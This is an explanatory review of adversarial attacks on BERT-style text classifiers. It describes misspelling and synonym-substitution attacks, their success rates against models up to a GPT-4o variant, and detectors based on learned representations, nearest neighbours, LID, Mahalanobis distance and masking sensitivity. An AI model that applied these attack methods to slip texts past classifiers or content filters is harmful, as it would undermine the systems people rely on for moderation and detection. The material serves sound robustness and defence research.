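# Explaining adversarial errors of text classifiers through learned representations and influence functions

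## How text classifiers are fooled and what an explanation must supply

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model misclassify it, in a way meant to leave the correct label unchanged. *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023) gives an example based on a sentence from the film website IMDB. The reviewer is glad of a film "that handles the probability of alien visits" and credits it with "appropriate depth and loving warmth". BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, classifies the original sentence as positive. It classifies the sentence as negative when two words are misspelled as "appr0priate" and "warDmth", or when "visits"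 is replaced with "trips" and "appropriate" with "adequate".

Few readers would mistake either altered version for a complaint. To look for the source of the error, we can compare the numbers that BERT computes for the altered sentence with those it computes for other texts, and see which are similar. We can also estimate which training reviews the answer depends on.

### From a sentence to a class

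BERT's makers first trained it to fill in missing words in a large body of ordinary text. Tonni and Dras then fine-tuned it, training it further on labelled examples of a single task. They added two layers of 768 units on top and let the training adjust every part of the model. A layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it. The lowest layers work on words and pieces of words, and the last one outputs a score for each class. The learned representation of an input is the list, or vector, that a given layer computes for it. The text affects the scores only through the vector computed by the penultimate layer, the one just before the last, so two texts with the same representation there get the same answer, even if their words differ.

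A standard formula turns the class scores into probabilities that sum to one. If *p* is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, the loss on that example is −log *p*, which is about 0.1 for *p* = 0.9 and about 2.3 for *p* = 0.1. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions of numbers, to make the average loss on the training examples small. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would grow as each parameter increased, and every training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The gradient can also be taken with respect to the vectors that represent the input's words, with the parameters held fixed. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) uses this gradient to rank words by importance, because a larger gradient at a word means that a small change to its vector would alter the loss more.

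### Two tasks and two attacks

Tonni and Dras studied two tasks, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. For sentiment analysis they used the IMDB dataset, which contains 50,000 film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, with an average length of 262 words. Natural language inference means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For this they used the MultiNLI dataset, in which each item pairs a premise with a hypothesis and is labelled "entailment" if the hypothesis follows, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. The texts are short, averaging 34 words, and the test pairs come from different sources than the training pairs, so this task is harder for BERT even without an attack.

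A character-level attack alters letters. Tonni and Dras used one that Pruthi and colleagues devised in 2019. It swaps two neighbouring letters inside a word, drops a letter, adds one, or replaces one with its neighbour on the keyboard. Tonni and Dras let it change up to half of the words in a text. A word-level attack replaces words with near-synonyms. For this, they used Jia and colleagues' faster version of a method that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018. It can replace almost every word if necessary.

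The target model, the classifier under attack, was the same fine-tuned BERT design throughout. Its accuracy fell as follows.

| Accuracy of BERT (%) | Unaltered text | Character-level attack | Word-level attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (two classes) | 92.9 | 36.6 | 70.0 |
| MultiNLI (three classes) | 82.0 | 48.5 | 68.6 |

Under the character-level attack, BERT does worse on IMDB than random guessing, which would score about 50%. This is possible because the attacker discards any alteration that leaves the answer correct and tries another. The figures therefore measure how well the model withstands deliberate attack, and ordinary typing errors would do much less damage.

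### How newer models hold up

These results date from 2023 and concern a model from 2018. In later tests, larger models were harder to fool but far from immune. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a word-level attack that uses only the label the model outputs. With up to 50 queries per text, it changed the model's answer on 90.7% of short film-review sentences for BERT, 89.6% for Llama 2 (an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters) and 71.7% for a model listed as GPT-4o, though the version name given is that of a "mini" variant from March 2025. On longer Yelp reviews, with up to 200 queries, the gap was wider: 97.1% for BERT, 63.1% for Llama 2 and 50.7% for GPT-4o. The attack also had to change more of the text to fool GPT-4o, 22% of the words in a Yelp review compared with 8% for BERT.

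Model size seems to explain some of this. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested models from a single family, Pythia, on IMDB, so little besides size varied. It tried a different kind of attack, GCG, which uses the gradient to find a string of tokens to insert. The attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and less than 20% of the time against the one with 12 billion. On another task, which depended on word length, larger models were no more robust.

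A newer design can also help, though the evidence is less clear. ModernBERT is a recent reworking of BERT that accepts much longer texts. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of how to judge long answers to questions, letter changes flipped a ModernBERT classifier's prediction on 25% of the texts, and synonyms did so on 15.6%. Both rates are low compared with BERT's, but the task and texts are different, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the model.

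Research on large language models has paid more attention to ordinary typing errors than to deliberate attacks. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 open models on texts with realistic typos. Performance on natural language inference held up comparatively well, and the accuracy of Qwen models hardly changed when a tenth of the words had a typo. Accuracy fell far more on arithmetic word problems, for large models as well as small ones. In *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), the highest typo rate reduced accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from 85.7% to 80.8% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 69.2% to 50.1% for the much smaller Llama-3-8B. Neither study chose its typos to make the models fail, so an attacker could probably cause larger losses. In the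 tests cited here of deliberate attacks on sentiment classification, the newest model is the GPT-4o variant, which is old by the standards of late 2026.

### When a changed answer is an error

All these success rates measure how often an attack changes the classifier's answer. A changed answer is an error only if the correct label stayed the same, which an attack program cannot check directly.

Misspellings are the easier case. In one MultiNLI example, the premise is that a firm's inventory strategy reflects its approach to risk, and the hypothesis is that one can work out the firm's attitude to risk from that strategy. The attack introduced the misspellings "strategxy" and "philkosophy", and BERT's prediction changed from entailment to neutral. Readers easily correct such slips, and Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*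 that the meaning survives as long as readers can do so. But readers do notice the errors. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to judge 15 English sentences with random letter edits, participants accepted fewer than five as natural on average, compared with ten when the edits were realistic keyboard slips.

Synonyms are more troublesome because replacing a word with one can make the correct label unclear. In another example from Tonni and Dras, the premise explains metonymy as a "figure of speech" and the hypothesis uses the same phrase. BERT correctly labelled the pair as entailment. The word-level attack replaced "figure" with "digit" in both sentences, and BERT changed its answer to "contradiction". Someone who treats "digit of speech" as an unknown technical term can still see that the hypothesis follows from the premise, but someone who reads the words as ordinary English finds both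 sentences meaningless and might choose "neutral". "Contradiction" is hard to defend on either reading, so BERT probably did make a mistake, but the original label is no longer a reliable standard for judging its answer.

"Digit" was swapped in for "figure" because the two are synonyms when "figure" means a numeral. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) traces many bad replacements to this neglect of word senses. A large share of the replacements made by four widely used substitution methods broke the grammar or changed the meaning, and the automatic filters meant to catch them missed many.

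Several groups have asked people to judge altered texts. Morris and colleagues had judges rate whether the changes preserved a passage's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. Two popular word-level attacks fell short. Alzantot's scored 2.70, and TextFooler, which had changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike", scored 3.28. The team then rebuilt TextFooler with a grammar checker and much stricter limits on how far a new word or sentence could differ from the original. Judges rated the new version's altered IMDB reviews at 4.06. But these changes cut the attack's success rate against BERT from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 95.1% to 14.8% on MultiNLI, so much of the model's apparent fragility came from loose limits on the attack.

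Preserving a text's meaning is a stricter requirement than preserving its label. If an attack replaces "ride" with "motorbike", a favourable review loses some of its sense but may still be recognisably favourable. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label the sentiment of original texts and of texts altered by nine word-level attacks. Participants were correct on 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. For two of the attacks they did little better than chance, at 55.4%. For the faster variant of Alzantot's attack, which Tonni and Dras followed, they were correct 84.2% of the time, not significantly worse than on the originals. That attack also scored highest for preserved meaning, but only 2.67 out of 4.

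On sentiment, then, most of the changed answers in Tonni and Dras are likely to be real errors, although Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words and a typical IMDB review is five times as long. The extra length probably helps the attacker, since one odd word matters less in a long review. Guo and colleagues' ten volunteers correctly labelled 90.6% of altered IMDB reviews but only 70.4% of altered single sentences. For inference, the evidence is thin and divided. In *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), three annotators correctly labelled 85% of altered IMDB reviews but only 70% of altered MultiNLI pairs. *BERT-ATTACK* attributes this to the many words that premise and hypothesis share, because changing one of them can break the link on which the label rests. In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021), which used a different source of synonyms, judges reached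 94% on IMDB and 91% on MultiNLI. Both were small checks by teams presenting their own attacks, and neither used Alzantot's. Any explanation of a word-level error on MultiNLI has to allow that some of the "errors" are reasonable responses to a damaged text.

Attacks may change the meaning of texts more often as models improve. In a shared task on misinformation, almost all of one team's examined attacks targeted a classifier already trained to resist attacks. According to *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human reviewers found that 7% of that team's altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. This is an extreme case, because the team's method could delete words and was not limited to synonyms. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a language model marked students' answers, and synonym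 swaps disturbed its marks more than any other alteration. But some swaps had made the answer wrong, so the lower mark was deserved.

### Three questions about one error

Suppose the edit hasn't changed the correct label, as in the review about alien visits, so BERT's "negative" is a mistake. Someone who asks why BERT made it may want to know any of three things.

*Which words changed the output?* If both versions of the text are available, one can test this by restoring "appropriate", leaving "trips" in place, and checking whether BERT returns to "positive". Without the original, one can rank the words by gradient, or hide them one at a time and see how the probabilities change. These methods identify one or more words, but they don't explain why BERT associates "adequate" with dislike.

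An explanation must show where the change to a sentence moved its representation. The original and altered sentences have different vectors at the penultimate layer. One can measure the distance between these vectors and look up the nearest neighbours of each, which are the training examples with the closest representations. If the altered sentence's nearest neighbours are negative reviews, the error began before the last layer.

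An explanation must identify which training data made the model respond this way. BERT learned its parameters from its training examples, so with other examples it might have treated "adequate" differently. An influence score estimates how the loss on the altered sentence would change if one training review had slightly more weight.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A training review can affect a prediction without resembling the input, and a close neighbour of the input may have had almost no effect on the parameters. To count as an explanation, each answer must make a testable claim that the model would have classified the sentence correctly if a particular word, vector or training example had been different.

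Most work on adversarial text aims to catch the altered input before it does harm. A detector is a second classifier, which *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a function *D* with *D*(*x*) = 1 if the text *x* is adversarial and 0 if it is clean. Their detector uses an existing model, trained to spot words that a program had replaced, to pick out the words that look most out of place. It then masks those words and treats a large shift in the target model's confidence as a sign of attack. Zhu and colleagues attribute its success to the first step, which finds words that do not fit their context. They argue that searching instead for the words that matter most to the prediction goes wrong because the attack has already changed the predicted label. Their method can thus flag "digit of speech" as suspicious and show that BERT's confidence depends on "digit", but it does not explain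 how BERT came to treat the word as it does.

Researchers train detectors on data that make it even easier to catch an error without explaining it. Tuck and Verma kept only alterations that had fooled the target model. Tonni and Dras started from texts that BERT had classified correctly and paired them with their altered versions. In both cases, a program had altered every misclassified text, so the adversarial examples include none of the mistakes that BERT makes on unaltered reviews, about 7% of the IMDB test set. A detector could therefore reach perfect accuracy by recognising traces of the alterations, without showing why the classifier was wrong.

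## Where a fooled input lies among the model's learned representations

Some detectors are based on the claim that an altered text has a learned representation unlike those of ordinary texts. If this is true, the model may make the error because training supplied few or no examples near that representation, so nothing pushed the model towards a sensible answer there.

BERT puts a marker at the start of every text, and each of its layers computes a vector of 768 numbers for that marker, which can represent the whole text. Ordinary texts are spread unevenly through this space of vectors. Researchers usually picture them as lying on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, the data manifold, much as towns lie on the surface of the Earth. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) review several views of where adversarial inputs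 lie relative to this manifold. Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that adversarial inputs fall into scattered pockets where ordinary data almost never occur. Others replied that these inputs form one continuous region very close to the manifold but not on it.

That debate was about images, where an attack can change every pixel by a tiny amount. A text attack has to replace whole letters or words, so altered texts may not leave the surface in the same way.

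### The labels of the nearest neighbours

An altered picture of a traffic sign still looks like the original, yet the network assigns it to another class. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, reason that some layer between the input and the output must have moved it towards the wrong class, and that the labels of its nearest neighbours should show this shift.

Papernot and McDaniel's method runs an input *x* through the network and finds its *k* nearest neighbours at every layer (*k* was 75 in their experiments). For each possible label *j*, the nonconformity α(*x*, *j*) is the number of neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. To judge whether this number is high, they compute the same count for several hundred held-out labelled inputs. The support for label *j* is the share of these calibration inputs whose count is at least as high as α(*x*, *j*).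 The method predicts the label with the most support and reports that support as the prediction's credibility.

Suppose a network has four layers, so that an input has 300 neighbours across them, and 90 of these have labels that differ from the best-supported label. If only 3% of the calibration inputs have 90 or more neighbours with differing labels, the credibility is 3%, however high the network's predicted probability is.

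On traffic signs, the network classified only 3.0% of images correctly after the CW attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. Using the neighbours' labels instead raised accuracy to 74.5%, because the altered images still had neighbours from the right class in the early layers. Against BIM, which takes many small steps along the gradient, accuracy rose only from 6.5% to 13.6%. Most of the remaining mistakes had low credibility, so the method could at least flag them. In the early layers, the altered images also had neighbours from a wider mix of classes than clean images did.

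An attacker who knows about the check can target the first layer by making an image's representation there match that of an image from another class. Papernot and McDaniel tried this, and it succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. But the successful images had become ambiguous or now showed the other digit, so it is doubtful whether the original labels still applied.

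These experiments were all on images, and they assume that inputs with similar raw features usually have the same label. This is usually true of pictures of digits with closely matching pixels, but the assumption is weaker for text because two film reviews can share almost all their words and have opposite labels. Neighbours in BERT's early layers are therefore probably less informative about the correct class.

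### How the neighbours' distances grow

Even without the labels, the distances to neighbours reveal the dimension of the surroundings. If towns are scattered evenly over flat land, the number within *r* kilometres of a given spot grows roughly as *r*². If they filled three-dimensional space, it would grow roughly as *r*³, so the exponent gives the dimension.

Ma and colleagues apply this to learned representations. If *F*(*r*) is the probability that a data point lies within distance *r* of the input, the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the value that *r* *F*′(*r*) / *F*(*r*) approaches as *r* shrinks to zero. When *F*(*r*) is proportional to *r*ᵐ, this equals *m*. In practice they estimate it from the distances *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ to the *k* nearest neighbours, in increasing order:

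LID(*x*) = −1 / [(1/*k*) Σ ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ)]

With four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID estimate is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. In the second case the input has no close neighbours but several at almost the same distance, which is typical of a point in a space with many dimensions. Doubling all the distances leaves both estimates unchanged, so LID does not measure how crowded the area is. Ma and colleagues construct two points with the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to them, but with LID estimates of 1.5 and 4.4.

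They expected adversarial images to have high LID because an attack that can change every pixel can push an image off the manifold in many directions. The altered image's neighbours then come from several parts of the manifold and together span more dimensions than any one part does.

To test this, Ma and colleagues computed the LID of each image at every layer and used the values to train a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up its inputs with learned weights. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the AUC was 98.9% for a CW optimisation attack and 82.4% for an attack that takes a single step along the gradient. They also added random noise to clean images, of the same size as the adversarial change. The noise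 barely affected LID, so the direction of a change mattered, not only its size.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is ineffective even on images when the attacker crafted them against a different network. Such images can still fool the target model, so either an error does not require high LID or the estimate misses it in these cases.

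### Measuring distance in text models

Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, extended LID to text. They fine-tuned BERT on IMDB and MultiNLI and attacked it with the character-level and word-level methods that Tonni and Dras later used. They also used a phrase-level attack, which translates a text into other languages and back until the model's answer changes. For each text, they estimated the LID of the first token's vector at each of BERT's twelve layers. They then trained a logistic regression on the twelve estimates, using 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing. Half of the texts were adversarial.

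Liu and colleagues also proposed their own measure, the MultiDistance Representation Ensemble (MDRE). It assumes that texts with the same predicted label lie on the same part of the manifold. An altered text that BERT wrongly calls negative is no longer on the positive part but not properly on the negative part either, so it should lie further from the closest training text predicted negative than a real negative review does. MDRE records the straight-line distance from each text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. They doubted that a single model's vectors would show the effect clearly, because text attacks change words, not the vectors directly. They therefore measured the distance in four models, BERT and its relatives RoBERTa, XLNet and BART, and gave all four distances to a logistic regression.

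| Detection accuracy (%) | Character-level | Word-level | Phrase-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LID | 91.4 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| IMDB, MDRE | 91.9 | 75.6 | 95.1 |
| MultiNLI, LID | 73.3 | 58.5 | 61.5 |
| MultiNLI, MDRE | 70.2 | 63.2 | 68.1 |

On reviews, position among the representations clearly separates most altered texts from the originals. The separation is much weaker on inference pairs, and for word-level changes LID does little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Liu and colleagues partly attribute this to the mismatch between MultiNLI's training and test pairs. Even unaltered test pairs may lie away from the training data, so altered ones stand out less.

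The detectors also needed many adversarial examples to learn from. When Tonni and Dras reran them on at most 10,000 texts, LID's accuracy on IMDB fell from 91.4% to 81.4% for character-level changes and from 84.1% to 67.5% for word-level ones.

MDRE's results are harder to interpret than they look because, as Liu and colleagues describe the algorithm, the predicted labels come from the target model even when the distances come from another one. With distances in BART alone, MDRE detected 89.5% of character-level cases on IMDB, about as many as with distances in BERT. But BART classified 82.9% of those altered reviews correctly. If the target model labels an altered positive review negative while BART places it among other positive reviews, its distance in BART to the nearest review labelled negative will be large. In such cases MDRE detects a disagreement between the two models, and the text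 may still lie on the manifold.

### Distance relative to a class's spread

Straight-line distance treats all directions alike, but representations usually vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A small step in a direction where ordinary texts barely vary can be more unusual than a large step elsewhere. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by measuring each deviation relative to the normal spread in its direction.

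Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, treat each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of points. From the training examples they compute the mean *μ*(*c*) of every class *c*, and one covariance matrix *Σ*, shared by all classes, which records the spread in every direction. For an input with representation *f*(*x*), the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c* is

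*d*²(*x*, *c*) = (*f*(*x*) − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*(*c*))

The score is minus the smallest of these distances, so a low score marks an unusual input.

In a two-dimensional example, two classes have means (−2, 0) and (2, 0) and share the covariance diag(4, 0.25), so each has a standard deviation of 2 horizontally and 0.5 vertically. The point (4, 0) lies 2 units from the second mean, and the point (2, 1.5) lies only 1.5 units from it. But the squared Mahalanobis distance from that mean is 2²/4 = 1 for (4, 0) and 1.5²/0.25 = 9 for (2, 1.5), because (2, 1.5) is three standard deviations from the mean in a direction where the class varies little.

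The classifier's probabilities would not reveal this. If the two classes are equally common, the Gaussian model gives (2, 1.5) an 88% probability of belonging to the second class, the same as for the class mean (2, 0), because only the horizontal position affects the choice between the classes. A point can therefore be very unusual without lowering the classifier's confidence. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason to look at the representation as well as the output.

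On CIFAR-10, with a standard image network, their method reached an AUC of 95.8% against the CW attack, compared with 82.2% for LID. They computed a score at several layers and used logistic regression to learn each score's weight. Scores from early layers often worked better than those from the last layer, which they attributed to early layers keeping more detail about the particular input.

The method's weak point is the covariance matrix. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated it from the penultimate layers of BERT and RoBERTa and found variances as small as 10⁻¹² in some directions. The formula divides by these variances, so a tiny error in one of them can dominate the computed distance. In the two-dimensional example, underestimating the vertical variance as 0.0025 would raise the squared distance of the ordinary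 point (2, 0.5) from 1 to 100. Outlying training examples also pull the estimated mean towards themselves and distort the estimated spread.

Yoo and colleagues address the first problem with kernel PCA, which re-expresses the vectors through a non-linear function and keeps only the directions that account for most of the variation. They address the second by estimating each class's mean and covariance from only the most tightly clustered subset of its training examples. They then estimate how probable a text's representation is and flag texts with low probability. The method needs no adversarial examples for training, so it cannot overfit to one attack.

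They tested the method on BERT and RoBERTa with four word-level attacks and four datasets, including IMDB. It had the highest AUC in 29 of 30 combinations, beating other methods that included a plain Gaussian fit, a method based on rare words and a language model's measure of fluency. One of the attacks was Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler. Even the reviews altered by this attack tended to have low probability at BERT's penultimate layer, while most unaltered reviews clustered where the probability was high. This is some of the more direct evidence that word-level changes can move a text away from the training data.

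It still does not show that the unusual position causes the error. Yoo and colleagues note that a harder test would include failed attacks, which are altered texts the model still classified correctly. If those also had low probability, the measure would be detecting odd wording in general. Ma and colleagues used random noise as a similar control for images.

### Which layers show the difference

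Tonni and Dras applied the Mahalanobis method to BERT in two ways. One used the score from the penultimate layer alone, and the other combined the scores from all the layers they added on top of BERT.

| Detection accuracy (%) | Penultimate layer alone | All added layers |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, character-level | 59.7 | 91.7 |
| IMDB, word-level | 53.6 | 81.5 |
| MultiNLI, character-level | 51.7 | 69.7 |
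| MultiNLI, word-level | 49.8 | 62.1 |

Random guessing on a test set of about 2,000 texts, the size used for IMDB, would usually give an accuracy within two points of 50%. At the penultimate layer, the distance to the nearest class mean therefore helps a little in detecting altered reviews and practically not at all in detecting altered inference pairs. When the other added layers are included, the distance identifies most of the altered reviews.

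One explanation is that the final layers remove the evidence. They are trained only to separate the classes, so they need not preserve anything else about a text. The vector BERT passes to them may still contain whatever was odd about the altered review, but they may discard it because it has no bearing on whether the review is positive or negative. By the penultimate layer, the altered review would look like an ordinary member of the wrong class. This agrees with what Lee and colleagues found for early layers in image networks.

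But the comparison covers only the two dense layers that Tonni and Dras added and the dropout layer between them, which sets half of the values to zero at random during training. All three sit above BERT's own twelve layers, so we can't use the figures to locate where in BERT the altered words first distort the representation. Liu and colleagues' LID detector does use all twelve layers, but it combines them into a single result.

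The high combined accuracy is possible even if no lower layer would succeed on its own. With one score, the detector can only set a threshold, but with several it can also use the relation between them. For example, it can flag a text that is far from every class at one layer and close to a class at the next, even if neither score is unusual by itself.

Yoo and colleagues' results also suggest that the penultimate layer holds some evidence, since their method worked there. Tonni and Dras used the ordinary covariance estimate, which may have been too unstable to show a difference that was there. The two studies also used different models and attacks. In Tonni and Dras's model, the penultimate layer comes after extra dense layers, which may have discarded more information. Applying the more robust estimate to each layer of their model would show how much of the gap in the table comes from the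 layers and how much from the estimate.

The measures work best at different layers. Ma and colleagues found that LID separated adversarial photographs best at the last layer of their network and hardly at all in the early ones. An input can be close to a class mean and still have neighbours spread over many dimensions, so whether it counts as unusual at a given layer depends partly on the definition.

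### Off the data or close to a boundary

A competing explanation is that altered texts need not be unusual. The decision boundary is the set of representations at which two classes get equal scores. If many ordinary texts lie close to it, a small change can move one of them across the boundary while keeping it among ordinary texts. The error would then come from the position of the boundary rather than from a gap in the training data.

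The two-class example shows why a detector could miss such a text. The boundary is the vertical line through 0. A text that moves from (0.2, 0) to (−0.2, 0) changes class, but its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest mean is 0.81 before and after. By that measure, the text is more typical than the point (4, 0), which is far from the boundary.

This works only because the two clouds overlap. If the means were ten standard deviations apart, the boundary would run through an empty gap, and any text near it would also be far from the data, so the two accounts would describe the same place. The near-chance results at Tonni and Dras's penultimate layer therefore fit two different situations. The altered texts may lie close to a boundary that runs through a region with plenty of data, or they may lie deep in the wrong class. The model's probabilities for those texts would help distinguish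 the two situations, because in a two-class task they would be near 50% in the first and near 100% in the second.

Fooled texts may lie near the boundary, because Liu and colleagues' attackers keep changing a text only until the answer changes. On images, attacks that stop at this point are much harder to detect. Ma and colleagues tried two versions of BIM on CIFAR-10, one that stopped as soon as the network made a mistake and one that always took 50 steps. LID detected the first with an AUC of 82.5% and the second with 99.8%. For a measure of how densely the training data surround the image, the figures were 68.4% and 98.7%. Images that had only just crossed the boundary looked much more normal, although LID still detected them at well above chance.

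For text, the most informative evidence is a side result in Liu and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT a second time with a different random seed, which changes the order of the training examples, among other things, and tested this second model on the texts that had fooled the first. It classified about 70% of the texts with word-level changes correctly on both tasks, but well under 50% of the character-altered reviews. Tonni and Dras list exactly these figures as BERT's accuracy under attack. By Liu and colleagues' account, however, the figures describe the retrained model, and the model that was attacked is wrong on every one of these texts. A better measure of its weakness is the share of its correct answers that the attacks overturned, which can be calculated from the number of texts in each set. Character-level changes overturned 53% on IMDB and 87% on MultiNLI, while word-level changes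 overturned 41% and 40%.

If training with a different random seed corrects the error, the altered text probably lay close to the first model's decision boundary. This explanation would apply to more than two-thirds of the word-level cases. It is less convincing for character-level changes to reviews, where the second model repeated the mistake more than half the time. The word-level figure also does not rule out the first account, because two training runs may disagree about a region where neither had training examples.

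Most later work starts from the off-manifold account. In *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mask words in a text, let a language model fill the gaps, and count how often the target model's answer changes. They argue that filling the gaps returns an altered text to the manifold, while an ordinary text is already there and keeps its label. Their detector outperformed earlier ones on three datasets, with four target models and four attacks. But replacing a word or two would also easily change the label of a text just across a boundary, so this success would be expected under either account.

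One could distinguish the two accounts by comparing altered texts with unaltered ones on which the model is equally uncertain. If the altered texts still lay further from the training data at the same layer, nearness to the boundary could not fully explain the difference. If the difference vanished, the detectors would have been measuring the model's uncertainty indirectly.

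## How stable the representation is when words are masked

The detectors described so far compare a text's representation with those of other texts. Tuck and Verma's Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS) instead changes a text slightly and measures how far its own representation moves. They assume that texts that fool the classifier lie near a decision boundary, where small changes easily alter its answer, and they expect the representation to be unstable there too.

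### Masking one word at a time

GPS first ranks the words of a text by importance. The main version measures importance by the size of the loss gradient, summed over the pieces if the model splits a word. Since a new text has no label, the loss is computed using the label that the model predicted.

GPS then takes the *K* most important words (20 in the main experiments) and replaces each in turn with a mask symbol, restoring it before masking the next. The model's last layer computes a vector for every word piece, and the average of these vectors serves as the representation of the whole text. If *e* is the representation of the full text and *ẽ*ₖ the representation with word *k* masked, the sensitivity of that word is the cosine distance between them:

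*s*ₖ = 1 − (*e* · *ẽ*ₖ) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*ẽ*ₖ‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Suppose *e* = (3, 4) and masking a word changes it to (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5 and their dot product is 24, so the sensitivity is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. If masking had produced (6, 8), the sensitivity would be 0, because the cosine depends only on direction.

Tuck and Verma give the example "The film was severely awful", in which an attack replaces "awful" with "terrible". In the altered sentence, masking "film" gives a sensitivity of 0.010, masking "severely" gives 0.012, and masking "terrible" gives 0.028. Masking "awful" in the original sentence gives only 0.014.

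The last component is the detector, a small recurrent network trained on labelled examples. It takes as input the sensitivity and importance of each word in text order, with zeros for the words that GPS did not mask.

### Instability across the whole text

Tuck and Verma tested GPS on IMDB, Yelp reviews and AG News, a set of short news items on four topics. They targeted two successors of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They used two word-level attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacements that fit the context, and one character-level attack, DeepWordBug. Each of the 18 combinations of dataset, model and attack had 5,000 texts for training and validating the detector and 1,000 for testing it.

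With gradient-ranked words, the average sensitivity was 0.028 for adversarial texts and 0.014 for unaltered ones. The ratio of the two, averaged over the 18 combinations, was 1.93. The difference is smaller when measured as an angle, because a cosine distance of 0.014 corresponds to about 10 degrees and 0.028 to about 14. Across all the ways of choosing words, adversarial texts were more sensitive than unaltered ones in 88.9% of experiments.

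When GPS masked 20 randomly chosen words instead, the ratio was still 1.88. This implies that masking the unaltered words of an adversarial text also moves its representation unusually far. Suppose instead that those words had the ordinary sensitivity of 0.013, and that an attack altered a tenth of the words and so about a tenth of a random sample. The altered words would then need an average sensitivity of about 0.14, eleven times as much, to produce the observed mean of 0.026. Gradient ranking finds many more of the altered words than random choice does, so its mean would be far above 0.026, but it was only 0.028.

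Text length complicates the comparison a little. Zhu and colleagues report median lengths of 44 words for AG News, 161 for IMDB and 152 for Yelp. Twenty random words therefore cover almost half of a median AG News item and will usually include some altered ones, but they cover only about an eighth of a median IMDB or Yelp text.

Instability of the whole text makes sense because every layer combines information from different words, so masking one word can change the vectors of all the others. If an altered review lies between the positive and negative classes, masking even an ordinary word may push it towards one of them. The sensitivity score can't confirm this because cosine distance measures how far the representation moved, but not whether it moved towards the correct class. The score also doesn't show whether instability causes the error, since every altered text in the experiment had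 fooled the model.

The choice of words made a bigger difference to detection. These are averages over the three datasets and two models:

| GPS detection accuracy (%) | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 71.0 | 78.3 | 83.4 |
| Gradient-ranked words | 83.2 | 89.4 | 92.9 |

The altered words may carry extra instability that the averages hide, but some of the gradient version's advantage could come from the importance scores alone. The detector receives these scores as input in both versions. In the random version, every chosen word gets a score of 1, so the scores add no information beyond which words GPS masked. In the gradient version, they measure how strongly the loss depends on each word. A test that masked random words but gave the detector their real gradient scores would separate the two effects.

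### Whether finding the altered words helps

Gradient ranking is good at finding the words an attack changed. In Yelp reviews with one to six altered words, the 20 top-ranked words included more than 80% of the altered ones. Rankings based on attention, the weights with which a model combines information from different words, did much worse on heavily altered reviews.

Tuck and Verma scored each ranking with NDCG, which is higher the nearer the altered words are to the top. They then tested whether better rankings went with more accurate detection. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the orderings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.66 for BERT-Attack and 0.52 for TextFooler. For DeepWordBug it was −0.10, not significantly different from zero. They infer that character-level attacks disturb the representation differently, so finding the misspelled words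 matters less.

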